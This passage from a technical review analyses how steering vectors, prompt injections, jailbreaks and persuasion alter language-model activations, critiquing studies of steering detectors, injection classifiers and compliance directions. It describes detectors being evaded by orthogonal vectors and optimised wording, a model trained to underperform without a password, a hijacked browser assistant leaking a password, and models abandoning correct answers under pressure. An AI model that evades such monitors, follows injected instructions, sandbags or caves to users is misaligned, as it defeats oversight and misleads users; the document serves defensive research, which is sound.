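Local intrinsic dimension behaves differently because it compares one activation with a reference collection of unsteered activations. Suppose an activation's two nearest neighbours in the collection are at distances 1 and 2. The average distance $\bar r$ is 1.5 and the largest distance $w$ is 2, so the estimate $\bar r/(w-\bar r)$ is 3. If a steering vector at right angles to the whole collection adds 93 to each squared distance, the neighbours are now at 9.70 and 9.85. Because these distances are almost equal, the estimate rises to about 127, and a study using this statistic would report that steering had raised the dimension.

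### Mixed sets and normalisation

Many sets of activations are only partly steered. An experimenter might add the vector only to the tokens of the answer, or pool steered runs with unsteered ones. If a share $p$ of the activations receives the vector, regardless of their content, the set consists of two clouds of the same shape whose centres are $s$ apart. Its covariance is

$$\Sigma' = \Sigma + p(1-p)\,ss^\top$$

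Steering half the activations adds variance along the new direction equal to a quarter of the vector's squared length, which is 23.25 for the long vector and 2 for the short one.

| Steered activations | Squared length of the vector | Centred effective rank | Uncentred counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| all | 8 | 2.60 | 3.12 |
| all | 93 | 2.60 | 1.38 |
| half | 8 | 3.57 | 3.54 |
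| half | 93 | 2.14 | 1.67 |

In the half-steered set, the centred effective rank is above its original value for squared lengths up to about 56 and below it for larger ones. If only one token in a hundred receives the long vector, the centred effective rank rises to 3.33. The same vector at the same strength can therefore lower the effective rank, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on what share of the activations in the set receive it.

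With per-token normalisation, adding a long steering vector can reduce the total variance without changing the effective rank. Suppose the example consists of eight activations with entries ±2, ±√2 and ±1, one for each combination of signs. Their variances are 4, 2 and 1, and each has a squared length of 7. Normalising them to length 1 gives variances of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which add up to 1. The long steering vector raises every squared length to 100, so the normalised variances become 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Their total is 7% of what it was without steering, but their proportions are the same, so the effective rank is still 2.60. If the activations have unequal lengths, the proportions and effective rank stay only approximately the same.

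Centred effective rank would thus miss a loss of 93% of the variance, but average similarity would reveal it, because the mean cosine over all pairs rises from 0 to 0.93. The loss also affects the model, since most current models normalise each activation before passing it to the attention heads and MLPs. The differences between tokens would therefore reach the next layer at about a quarter of their usual size. This is perhaps the most plausible way for a very strong vector to narrow a model's computation, although the residual stream still carries the original differences in full.

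At ordinary strengths, the effect is small. The vector in the example is 3.6 times as long as the activations, but Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary steering vectors on their mathematical problems, and these were only 18–33% as long as a typical activation. If such a vector is at right angles to the activations, normalisation removes at most about 10% of the variance. Adding the vectors at every token still lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.6 points in all six combinations of model and test set, so a vector can evidently reduce accuracy without removing much of the variation between tokens.

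### The entropy of the next token

An added vector can change the model's uncertainty even when it does not change the centred geometry. If the vector enters just before the model computes its scores for the vocabulary, and we ignore the final normalisation, it adds the same amount to a given token's score on every prompt, so the spread of the scores across prompts stays the same. For example, suppose it raises the score of token A by 3 relative to its only rival, B. The entropy then falls from 0.69 to 0.19 on a prompt where the two had equal scores, and rises from 0.19 to 0.69 on a prompt where B led by 3.

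Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with a vector pointing from the average high-entropy activation to the average low-entropy one, which they added only at tokens where the model was uncertain. It lowered next-token entropy at 54–98% of these tokens, depending on the model and test set, while random vectors of the same length did so at 50–56%. The vector was built to reduce entropy, but it did so reliably in one setting and barely more often than chance in another. Accuracy showed no clear gain or loss, changing by an average of −0.22 points across the six settings.

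### Removing directions and edits that depend on the input

Experimenters can also steer by removing a direction. If $u$ has length 1, they replace $x$ with $x-(u^\top x)u$, which sets the variance along $u$ to zero. Removing the direction of largest variance from the running example leaves variances of 2 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.89. The ordinary rank can fall by at most one, but the effective rank can rise. For a cloud with variances of 93, 4, 2 and 1, removing the direction of largest variance raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 2.60. In a model where a massive activation dominates the variance, removing that direction would make the activations look far more diverse.

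The number of directions removed is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) represented each of several kinds of refusal, such as refusing deceptive requests or refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, by two directions. It removed one pair at a time, at most two dimensions out of thousands, and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing over complying. Removing the pair for one kind of refusal often shifted the other kinds about as much as its own, and the effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the directions for deceptive requests affected the other kinds broadly, while removing those for sexual content had a more local effect.

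Other edits depend on the activation they change. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put the common methods into one formula. If a layer computes $Wh+b$ from its input $h$, an intervention of strength $m$ changes the output by

$$\Delta h = m\,(\Delta W\,h+\Delta b)$$

A steering vector is the case with $\Delta W=0$, so it amounts to a change in the layer's bias. Fine-tuning usually changes $W$, and its effect then varies with the input. In general, an edit $\delta(x)$ gives the covariance

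$$\operatorname{Cov}(x+\delta)=\Sigma+\operatorname{Cov}(\delta)+\operatorname{Cov}(x,\delta)+\operatorname{Cov}(\delta,x)$$

The edits can add variation to the activations or cancel variation that was already there. An edit that moves every activation halfway to the mean cuts all variances to a quarter of their original values but leaves the effective rank unchanged.

The edits that Zhang and colleagues proposed in place of a fixed vector vary a good deal in direction, even though all of them aim to increase confidence. Across 400 uncertain tokens in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the median cosine between two edits at layer 19 was 0.21, and it took 32 principal components to explain half of the edits' variance. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the rank of the edited activations, which also depends on the cross terms between the edits and the original activations. The median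 edit was only 6% as long as the activation it changed, so the effect on rank is probably small, whether it is an increase or a decrease.

### Which directions effective vectors use

The running example assumes that the added vector is at right angles to the original variation, and trained vectors come fairly close to this. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, by adding vectors to the original models. One fixed vector per chosen layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. The paper then ranked the directions of activation space by the variance of the original model's activations. The top tenth held only 1–2% of the vectors' squared length, compared with 10% for a random vector. Vectors confined to the top 30% of directions did not recover the gain.

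Such a vector adds variance in a direction that had little before. If a set mixes steered and unsteered activations, its effective rank should rise while the vector is short and fall only when the vector is long enough to dominate the variance. These vectors improved the models' reasoning and did not push them toward a particular answer, so vectors built to manipulate a model could have different effects.

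Many different vectors can also have similar effects. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors one after another on a small reasoning model, making each set orthogonal to all the earlier ones at every layer. On a test of scientific knowledge, the model's accuracy was 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. A detector tuned to the first set could therefore miss the other seven, which work nearly as well.

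The algebra covers only the injection layer, and there is some evidence that later layers turn a constant shift into changes that depend on the input. Fixed vectors worked well at the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. When Cai and colleagues let the vector's strength vary from token to token, performance improved at all four late layers they tested. They suggest that only a vector added early passes through enough nonlinear processing to have different effects in different contexts. If so, centred diversity could rise or fall in the layers after the injection.

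### Steered activations lie off the usual path

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt could produce. If the model uses smooth activation functions, the squared distance between the steered activation for one prompt and the natural activation for another is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and this one is not zero everywhere because some weights make the two activations differ. A match therefore has probability zero for randomly initialised weights, and earlier work showed that a finite amount of training preserves this kind of property. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability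 of matching any of them is also zero.

The result also covers vectors computed from the model's own average activations. If someone chooses a vector that produces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

This proof does not show how far steered activations are from natural ones, and it implies nothing about rank. Prompts produce a finite set of points in a continuous space, so almost any change moves an activation off that set. The same proof works for a vector a billionth as long, which would change nothing that matters. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work whether prompts can produce nearly the same activations as steering. Their proof also does not cover rounding in real computers, although a model with weights rounded to four bits behaved the same way in their experiments.

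Those experiments, on three models with up to about a billion parameters, used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. Choosing the nearest token at each position usually recovered the original prompt even from steered activations. The steered activations had moved away from every natural activation tried, but were usually still closest to those for their own prompt. The prompt's content therefore seems to survive steering, which fits the algebra, since adding the same vector to every activation preserves the differences between them.

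They also tried to use text alone to reproduce a vector that suppresses refusals, by showing a model up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. A vector and a prompt can evidently produce similar behaviour through different activations, so a change in rank under one is weak evidence of how rank changes under the other.

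Very strong vectors degrade the output. Xu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B toward traits such as power-seeking. For each question they used two prepared answers, one with the trait and one without. They measured preference by the relative probability of the two answers and "utility" by their total probability. Preference at first rose roughly in proportion to the vector's strength, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction.

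They explain the decline by supposing that activations normally stay near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that later layers cannot properly process activations far from it. They model the loss with

$$D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $m_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation lies on the manifold, and $L$ and $p$ set how quickly quality decays. Curves built from this factor usually explained over 95% of the variation. But they have separate parameters for positive and negative strengths, and a curve this flexible will fit most smooth humps. The fit does not measure any distance from a manifold, and the shrinking of token differences under normalisation would also predict a decline. Utility as defined also falls when a model gives a perfectly good answer in other words.

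If strong steering makes the output incoherent, it might well increase the diversity of the text's token representations, as shuffling ordinary text does. A fall in diversity would then indicate moderate steering at most.

### Better rankings with less spread

In one case, steering reduced the spread of activations, and the model's judgements improved. In *RankSteer*, Wang, Chen and Verberne (2026) studied language models that rank search results by answering "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a document is relevant to a query. They rescaled the last token's activation along two main directions. The decision direction separates the output scores for "Yes" and "No", and the evidence direction captures other differences between relevant and irrelevant documents. They used a third direction, drawn from role instructions in the prompt, to adjust how strongly they rescaled the activation along the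 decision direction.

The documents for one query lie roughly along a line in the plane of the two main directions. The table gives averages over 38 queries in Llama 3.1 8B. Dispersion is the standard error of the fitted line, and nDCG@10 scores the top ten results from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Change in nDCG@10 | Change in dispersion | Change in total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankSteer | +0.0134 | −63% | −10.6% |
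| Random directions | −0.0009 | −1% | −0.2% |
| Shrinking toward the mean | −0.0020 | −2% | −12.0% |

General compression removed slightly more variance than RankSteer did but made the rankings marginally worse, so RankSteer's gain depended on which directions shrank. Some of the fall in dispersion is probably built into the method, because shrinking the decision coordinate directly reduces the scatter measured along it, and random directions hardly touch that coordinate. RankSteer also improved the rankings only slightly, but the result is still evidence against treating a loss of spread as a loss of judgement.

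### Why the best detector reads a direction

If an added vector shifts the mean and leaves the covariance alone, a detector should look for the shift. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, make this precise by assuming that activations for prompts similar to the one at hand follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Steering changes the mean to $\mu+s$. For an observed activation $h$, the log of the ratio between its probability density with steering and without is

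$$s^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)-\tfrac12\,s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s$$

Each log density contains the same quadratic term $-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, so these cancel, leaving an expression linear in $h$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, setting a threshold on this expression detects the most steered activations possible for a given false-alarm rate. The expression, which engineers call a matched filter, measures how far $h$ has moved along $s$, and the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which activations already vary a lot. The spread of the activations is the same under both hypotheses, so it does not help distinguish them.

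The filter works better when the signal-to-noise ratio $\sqrt{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}$ is higher. In the running example, a vector of squared length 8 along the direction with variance 4 has a ratio of 1.41, and the filter catches 41% of steered activations at a 5% false-alarm rate. Along the direction with variance 1, the ratio is 2.83 and the filter catches 88%. Vectors like those of Cai and colleagues, which avoid the high-variance directions, should therefore be especially easy to detect for someone who knows the direction, even though they don't change the centred effective rank.

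The filter works only if the vector and the activation expected without it are known. If the vector is unknown, one can test whether activations lie unusually far from their normal mean, which still tests position rather than spread. But if steering also changes the covariance, as input-dependent edits can, the quadratic terms no longer cancel and spread becomes informative. Spread could also become informative at layers after the injection.

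### Models trained to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether a model can learn to detect a steering vector in its own activations. They made vectors for 500 concepts by subtracting the average activation for neutral words from the activation for a request such as "Tell me about London". They added a vector to the activation at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network, and trained seven models to report whether a vector had been added and which concept it encoded.

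The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of 121 new concepts and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. Before training it had detected 7.9%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven models raised a false alarm in the main test, but it had only 125 clean trials, so a true rate of 1% or 2% could easily have gone unnoticed. In separate runs that varied the injected token, Gemma 2 9B had false-alarm rates of 4–6%. Its detection rate rose sharply with the strength of the vector, from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, much as it would for a matched filter.

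Detection failed for vectors that pointed elsewhere. The experimenters computed vectors in other ways and rescaled them to the usual length:

| Method for computing the vector | Cosine with the training type | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
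| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model had evidently learned to recognise a family of directions rather than disturbances in general. It failed to detect random directions partly because an eighth of its training examples contained random vectors, which it learned to ignore. Training explains the other failures less easily. It is unclear whether the missed vectors would have changed the model's behaviour, but the orthogonal vectors of Cai and colleagues suggest that vectors can change behaviour without resembling each other.

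In Gemma 2 9B, the disturbance from an injected vector gradually turned toward an axis shared by all concepts as it passed through the later layers. Its average cosine with that axis rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41. The disturbances for different concepts therefore became more alike, but in the trained model this convergence accompanied detection of the steering rather than compliance with it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa could also predict the final disturbance from the injected vector with a single linear map plus a constant. Adding the predicted disturbance directly at layer 41 gave the same probability of a detection report, 0.50, as letting the injected vector pass through the layers. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.33.

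Detection training did not protect the models from steering. On 150 factual questions, the experimenters added vectors that pushed five models toward a particular wrong answer. Every model gave that answer more often after detection training than before, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The rate for Gemma 2 9B rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The increase is partly because untrained models became incoherent under strong vectors. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, so they did not count as the intended wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

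Damage from the training probably explains much of the rest. Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0% after it was trained to detect injections. Without a steering vector, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. With a vector that encouraged compliance, the trained version complied 32–36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength tested.

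## Injected instructions and jailbreak prompts: what the measurements show

Unlike a steering vector, an injected instruction adds text to the prompt, and the model has to process that text whether or not it follows the instruction. Algebra alone is therefore not enough to predict whether the diversity of the activations will rise or fall. The best experimental support for a fall comes from *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *Holes in Latent Space*. The paper uses persistent homology, which describes a set of activations by its clusters and loops instead of its directions.

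### Clusters and loops

Persistent homology joins any two points that are at most a distance $\epsilon$ apart, and fills in every triangle whose corners are all joined. As $\epsilon$ grows, separate points merge into clusters, chains of points close into loops, and triangles eventually fill the loops. A loop's lifetime is the difference between the $\epsilon$ at which it forms and the larger $\epsilon$ at which it is filled.

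The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate clusters. When $\epsilon$ reaches 1, the sides appear, merging the clusters into one and leaving a loop around the empty middle. When $\epsilon$ reaches 1.41, the diagonals appear, triangles fill the square and the loop disappears, so its lifetime is 0.41. All three mergers happen at a distance of 1. In general, the average merging distance measures how far apart neighbouring points are.

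### Clean and poisoned inputs in six models

Fay and colleagues studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters: two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. They used the test set of TaskTracker, a collection of over 62,000 inputs, each combining a user's request with a block of retrieved text. The block is harmless in clean inputs and contains a second task the user did not ask for in poisoned ones. Because analysing the full set would have taken too much computation, they drew 64 random subsamples of 4,096 last-token activations from each class at each of five layers. They then summarised the clusters and loops in each subsample with 41 statistics.

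The average merging distance was larger for poisoned inputs in all six models. Poisoned subsamples also tended to have fewer loops, which formed at greater distances and lasted longer. For three of the models, the table shows how many more loops the clean subsamples had on average:

| Layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 119 | 59 |
| 16 | 18 | 155 | 49 |
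| 24 | 80 | 154 | 117 |
| 32 | 192 | 166 | −136 |

The difference reversed at the last layer in Phi-3-mini. Llama 3 70B showed no consistent difference in the number of loops, and the difference in lifetimes reversed at layer 32 in Mixtral. The other three models fit the whole pattern, apart from a few differences close to zero. The deepest layer examined was the 32nd, so more than half of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers were not examined.

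Fay and colleagues also report that the lifetimes were more even in clean subsamples, as measured by their entropy. This is probably not a separate finding, because a set with more loops tends to have higher entropy anyway (the entropy of $n$ equal lifetimes is $\ln n$).

The pattern was less consistent when the influence came from training. In the version of Mistral trained to underperform without a password, the last-layer loops formed later and lasted longer when the password was present and the model was answering normally.

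### How activations can be both compressed and dispersed

Fay and colleagues call their result "topological compression" but also describe the poisoned activations as more dispersed. These descriptions are compatible because "compression" here means that the activations form fewer loops, and "dispersed" means that neighbouring activations lie further apart. Neither term refers to the number of directions over which the activations spread.

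A difference in scale could explain two of the three changes. If the square doubles in size, its corners merge at a distance of 2 and its loop lasts from 2 to 2.83, so the loop's lifetime doubles to 0.83, but the effective rank stays the same. Poisoned activations that were further from their mean but had the same shape would therefore have larger merging distances and longer-lived loops.

A change of scale cannot explain the drop in loops, but fewer loops do not imply fewer directions either. For example, if eight points form two unit squares in a row, with their centres 5 apart, the average merging distance is 1.43. There are three loops, one in each square and a very brief one that forms as the squares join. If the points instead form a regular octagon with sides of length 2, the average merging distance rises to 2, and there is only one loop, which lasts from 2 to 4.83.

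This rearrangement reproduces all the changes Fay and colleagues found under attack: neighbours are further apart, and there are fewer but longer-lived loops. Yet the effective rank rises from 1.17 to 2, because the two squares lie almost along a line while the octagon spreads equally over both directions of the plane. Topological compression can therefore occur while diversity increases, so the loops alone don't show whether the poisoned activations occupied fewer directions.

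### Classifying thousands of prompts at once

A simple classifier using the topological statistics distinguished poisoned subsamples from clean ones without error at every layer tested in all six models. But each subsample contained 4,096 prompts of the same class, whereas a browser assistant has to classify one web page, and the last-token activation of a single prompt is one point, which has no loops.

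Large sets of prompts are much easier to classify than single prompts. Suppose a quantity averages 0.1 standard deviations higher in poisoned prompts. A threshold halfway between the two averages would classify 52% of single prompts correctly, barely better than guessing. The average over 4,096 independent prompts varies 64 times less, so the same threshold would classify 99.9% of such averages correctly. Topological statistics seem to benefit similarly, although they are not simple averages. At the later layers of Mistral, subsamples of only 100 activations were enough for perfect classification.

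The subsamples also overlapped, because 64 sets of 4,096 activations add up to 262,144 per class, more than four times the size of the whole collection. The classifier's test sets must therefore have shared many activations with its training sets. This makes the perfect score less impressive, although the difference between the classes is probably real.

Fay and colleagues also classified single activations from Mistral, using standard linear methods that ignore loops. The best of these was 99.5% accurate at layer 1 and made no errors at the other four layers. Like the matched filter for steering vectors, a linear classifier measures where an activation lies along some direction, so it can detect poisoned inputs without any information about diversity. At layer 1, information from the rest of the prompt has had only one opportunity to reach the last token, so the classifier is more likely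 to be detecting suspicious text than detecting that the model will follow it.

Another test used attacks from a public competition, including some that contestants had designed to evade an activation-based detector. At layer 16 of Mistral, the clean set had 12 loops and the attack set had 4. But the clean set began with 64 clusters and the attack set with 50. Since every point starts as its own cluster, the attack set appears to have contained fewer points, which alone would tend to reduce the number of loops and increase the spacing. The mean merging distance was lower in the attack set than in the clean set (51.7 versus 55.4), but the median was higher (58.9 versus 56.1). Fay and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to a few attack activations that lay very close together. The test therefore provides little evidence that the pattern survives attempts to evade detection.

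### Obeyed, refused and ignored instructions

Only the injected instructions that a model obeys count as steering. Fay and colleagues sorted the poisoned prompts into those where the model executed the injected request, those where it refused and those where it carried on as if the request were absent. They then used a statistic that is closer to effective rank than a count of loops. For each prompt, they took the difference between its last-token activation and a baseline activation, found the 30 most similar differences, and computed the variances $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ of these neighbours along their principal directions. The local dispersion ratio is

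$$\text{LDR} = \frac{\lambda_2+\lambda_3+\cdots}{\lambda_1}$$

A cloud with variances of 4, 2 and 1 has a ratio of 0.75. If all the variance lay in one direction, the ratio would be 0.

In the first eight layers, clean prompts had higher ratios than prompts with injections. Around layer 16, executed and ignored injections often had higher ratios than clean prompts, while refused injections had lower ones. Activations in the middle layers were therefore locally more diverse when the attack succeeded and less diverse when the model refused it, which is the opposite of what the claim about steering predicts.

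Fay and colleagues attribute the increase to the model devoting extra capacity to elaborating the injected request. That could be true of executed injections, but ignored injections also had high ratios, and a model that ignores a request has nothing to elaborate. A simpler explanation is that poisoned prompts differ from each other in both the user's task and the injected one. Refusals may have low ratios because the model is about to write much the same apology each time. If so, the drop is the ordinary loss of diversity that occurs whenever many prompts lead to the same output.

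The researchers chose 30 neighbours because that number best separated clean from poisoned prompts, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The average cosine distance between two prompts' difference vectors mostly differed in the same direction. In the deeper layers, it was typically larger between two poisoned prompts than between two clean ones, although in Llama 3 70B it was smaller in the middle layers.

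### The reversal near layer 12

Fay and colleagues also examined how each prompt's activation changes from one layer to the next. For Mistral, they plotted each of an activation's 4,096 entries as a point, with its value at one layer on the horizontal axis and its value at the next layer on the vertical axis. If the activation changes very little between layers, the points lie close to the diagonal. Larger changes scatter the points and create loops. The researchers added up the loops' lifetimes and averaged the totals over 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts.

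In Mistral's early layers, the total was higher for clean prompts. It then fell for clean prompts and rose for poisoned ones, and the two groups diverged sharply around layer 12, with poisoned prompts higher. In Llama 3 8B, the order reversed around layer 15 or later. In Phi-3-mini, clean prompts stayed higher throughout. Injected instructions would therefore appear to simplify the processing if researchers measured only the early layers, but to complicate it if they measured only the later layers of Mistral or Llama.

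The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the entries, so it depends on comparing the same entry at both layers. Unlike the global analysis, this one gives a number for each prompt. However, the points always lie in a plane, so the number measures how irregularly the entries change between layers, not how many directions a set of activations occupies.

### Shorter-lived loops under the same name

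The phrase "topological compression" has since taken on a nearly opposite meaning. *The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) applied persistent homology to attention weights in six small models, including BERT and DistilGPT2. Each token in a prompt was a point, and the distance between two points depended on the attention weights between them. One experiment prefixed customer reviews with text meant to make a model underperform. Another prefixed programming exercises with text meant to override the model's instructions. Each condition had 20 to 50 samples, and most of the analysis used layer 6.

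Under attack, the loops were shorter-lived or more tightly clustered. Tsai and colleagues define compression partly by shorter lifetimes, and say that their results align with those of Fay and colleagues. A comparison with their first experiment shows how different the two results are:

| | Loops between prompts, from activations | Loops between tokens, from attention |
|---|---|---|
| Number under attack | mostly fewer | higher peak |
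| Distance at which they form | greater | smaller |
| Lifetime | longer | shorter |

One result concerns how prompts differ from each other, and the other concerns how tokens within a prompt attend to each other. Both could therefore be correct, but they don't confirm the same effect.

Prompt length might explain some of the second result. In the review experiment, the attack prompts began with an extra passage that the comparison prompts lacked. More tokens can form more loops. Each token's attention weights also have to add up to one, so the average weight falls as the prompt gets longer, which changes the distances even if the extra passage is harmless.

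The attacks also probably did not steer these models. Most of them, including BERT, learned to analyse text or fill in missing words and do not answer requests, so an attack cannot divert them from a requested task. The hijacked answers that Tsai and colleagues print are illustrations, not actual outputs. The experiments can therefore show how attention changes with the wording of an attack, but not what happens when a model follows one.

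### Why adversarial prompts might have a higher dimension

Yung and colleagues expect local intrinsic dimension to rise under attack. They think adversarial prompts exploit rarely visited regions of word-vector space. These regions are less well defined and more complex than those ordinary prompts occupy, so their local dimension should be higher. They report that measurements from their separate text classifier capture this difference.

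A high estimate of local dimension might only mean that a prompt is unusual. Distance from all the harmless prompts in the reference collection is enough to make the estimate large, just as a long steering vector raised it from 3 to 127 in the earlier example. A harmless prompt in a strange style should therefore get a high estimate too.

Their detector catches about 99% of adversarial prompts, but dimension is only one of its two inputs. The other is a measure of curvature, which depends on the lengths of consecutive words' vectors and the angle between them. The detection rate therefore does not show how well dimension works by itself.

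### Local changes without global disruption

An attack might also change a model's behaviour while barely changing the overall diversity of its representations. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones in instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They averaged the attention weights and activation lengths for each kind of prompt. The average activation lengths looked broadly similar, especially in Llama and Mistral, and differed mainly at particular layers and token positions. They concluded that jailbreaks make targeted changes to otherwise normal processing.

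This is plausible, but neither quantity measures diversity. A hundred activations of length 1 have the same average length whether they are all identical or all at right angles to each other. Averaging over prompts can also hide large changes that occur at different positions in different prompts.

Kadali and Papalexakis then intervened in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. For each new prompt, they estimated from each layer's output how likely the prompt was to be a jailbreak, and skipped the layers where the estimate exceeded 70%. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention parts of the layers blocked 61 of the jailbreaks.

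Truncated, repetitive and incoherent outputs all counted as successful defences, so the model may have just broken down in some of the blocked jailbreaks. The experiment shows that the selected layers helped produce the harmful answers, but it is weaker evidence that the jailbreak was confined to them. The researchers also caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

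### Eight directions that control compliance

Better causal evidence comes from *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The models played a customer service agent for a fictional company and received 300 queries, some of which told them to abandon this role. Whenever a model complied with such an attack, the experimenters reran the query and replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the average activation from runs in which the model had resisted. The flip rate is the share of compliant runs in which the model then resisted.

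In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, replacing the last token's activation had little effect on whether the model complied up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it flipped the outcome about 90% of the time. A classifier could tell attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. The model therefore represents the attack many layers before the last token's activation has much influence on compliance.

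To find out how much of the activation mattered, Wen and colleagues replaced only part of it. If $h$ is the activation of a compliant run, $\mu_{\text{res}}$ the resistant average and $P_k$ the projection onto the $k$ directions of largest variance in the pooled activations, the new activation is

$$h' = h + P_k\,(\mu_{\text{res}} - h)$$

The table gives the flip rates at the most influential layer of three models:

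| Model | 1 direction | 4 directions | 8 directions | 16 directions | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 63.1% | 81.0% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.3% | 74.1% | 80.2% | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6% | 70.9% | 72.5% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

In the smallest model, eight directions out of 2,560 gave a flip rate of 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for the full activation. The flip rate depended on which directions were chosen. In a slightly different version of the test, eight directions chosen by variance gave 85.7%, and eight random ones with the same total strength gave 38.1%.

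A cause with so few dimensions need not reduce the diversity of the activations. Suppose the last-token activations of many prompts spread equally over 100 directions, so that their effective rank is 100. If obeying an attack moves every activation by the same amount along eight of these directions, the centred effective rank remains 100. If it makes all the activations identical along those eight directions, the effective rank falls to 92. If it moves different activations by different amounts along eight previously unused directions, the effective rank can rise to 108. In this example, the number of directions that control compliance limits how much the effective rank changes, but does not determine whether it rises or falls.

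The full replacement gives every compliant run the same last-token activation at layer 24, which removes all diversity there. The model then resists the attack in about nine out of ten cases. Later layers can still get the details of each query from the other tokens, which keep their own activations. But at the last token, a complete collapse across prompts accompanied a return to the operator's instructions, which is hard to reconcile with treating such a collapse as a sign of hijacking.

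Differences in wording between successful and failed attacks do not fully explain the flips. For prompts that produced compliance on some attempts and resistance on others, inserting the average from resistant runs at layer 24 raised the probability of resistance from 0.57 to 0.93. Inserting the average from compliant runs left it almost unchanged at 0.54, and inserting a random vector of matched size lowered it to 0.15.

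The result is much less certain for realistic attacks. On two public collections of varied injections, the highest flip rates were only about 12%, while two collections with more uniform wording gave 66% and 70%. Wen and colleagues also tried 600 prompts with the instruction hidden in retrieved text, as in the attack on Comet. With the resistant average from those prompts, the flip rate reached 43.3% at the last layer, the same as for a random vector. But in a smaller test on 60 other prompts, the difference between resistant and compliant runs from the direct attacks flipped 95.5% of compliant runs at layer 24. In a related comparison, restricting the change to eight directions gave a flip rate of 85.0%, compared with 95.0% for the full replacement.

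Wen and colleagues then trained a linear detector of attacks at each of several layers. The AUC was 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.993 at layer 24. When they disguised the attacks by replacing letters with similar-looking digits, the layer 1 detector caught only 13.3% of them, while the layer 24 detector caught them all. The layer 1 detector evidently relied on the attacks' spelling. The almost perfect separation that Fay and colleagues found at layer 1 calls for caution because it could also depend on surface features of the text.

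An attacker with full access to the late detector could sometimes evade it too. Optimising the wording of the injections against the detector's score reduced the share it caught from 100% to 48% at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the model still complied with the injections.

Replacing a single token's activation also had less effect in reasoning models, in models that route each token through only some of their parts, and in tasks where the model acts over many steps. Wen and colleagues suggest that compliance in these cases may be spread over many generated tokens. The hijacked browser assistant was acting over many steps when it looked up the password and posted it, so its compliance may not have depended on eight directions at any one token.

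## Persuasion: what changes inside a model that gives way

Persuasion's effects inside a model are easier to study than those of most kinds of steering, because researchers can keep the question and answer options fixed and vary only the appeal. In the best-studied case, the appeal redirects a few attention heads, but their outputs keep the same three-dimensional arrangement.

### How often models abandon correct answers

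Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, asked nine models multiple-choice questions, then spent three turns arguing for a wrong option if the model's first answer was right, or for the right option if it was wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its correct answers, which cut its accuracy from 55.9% to 27.3%. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97% of its correct answers and accepted 99% of the corrections, so it seems to have adopted whatever the user asserted.

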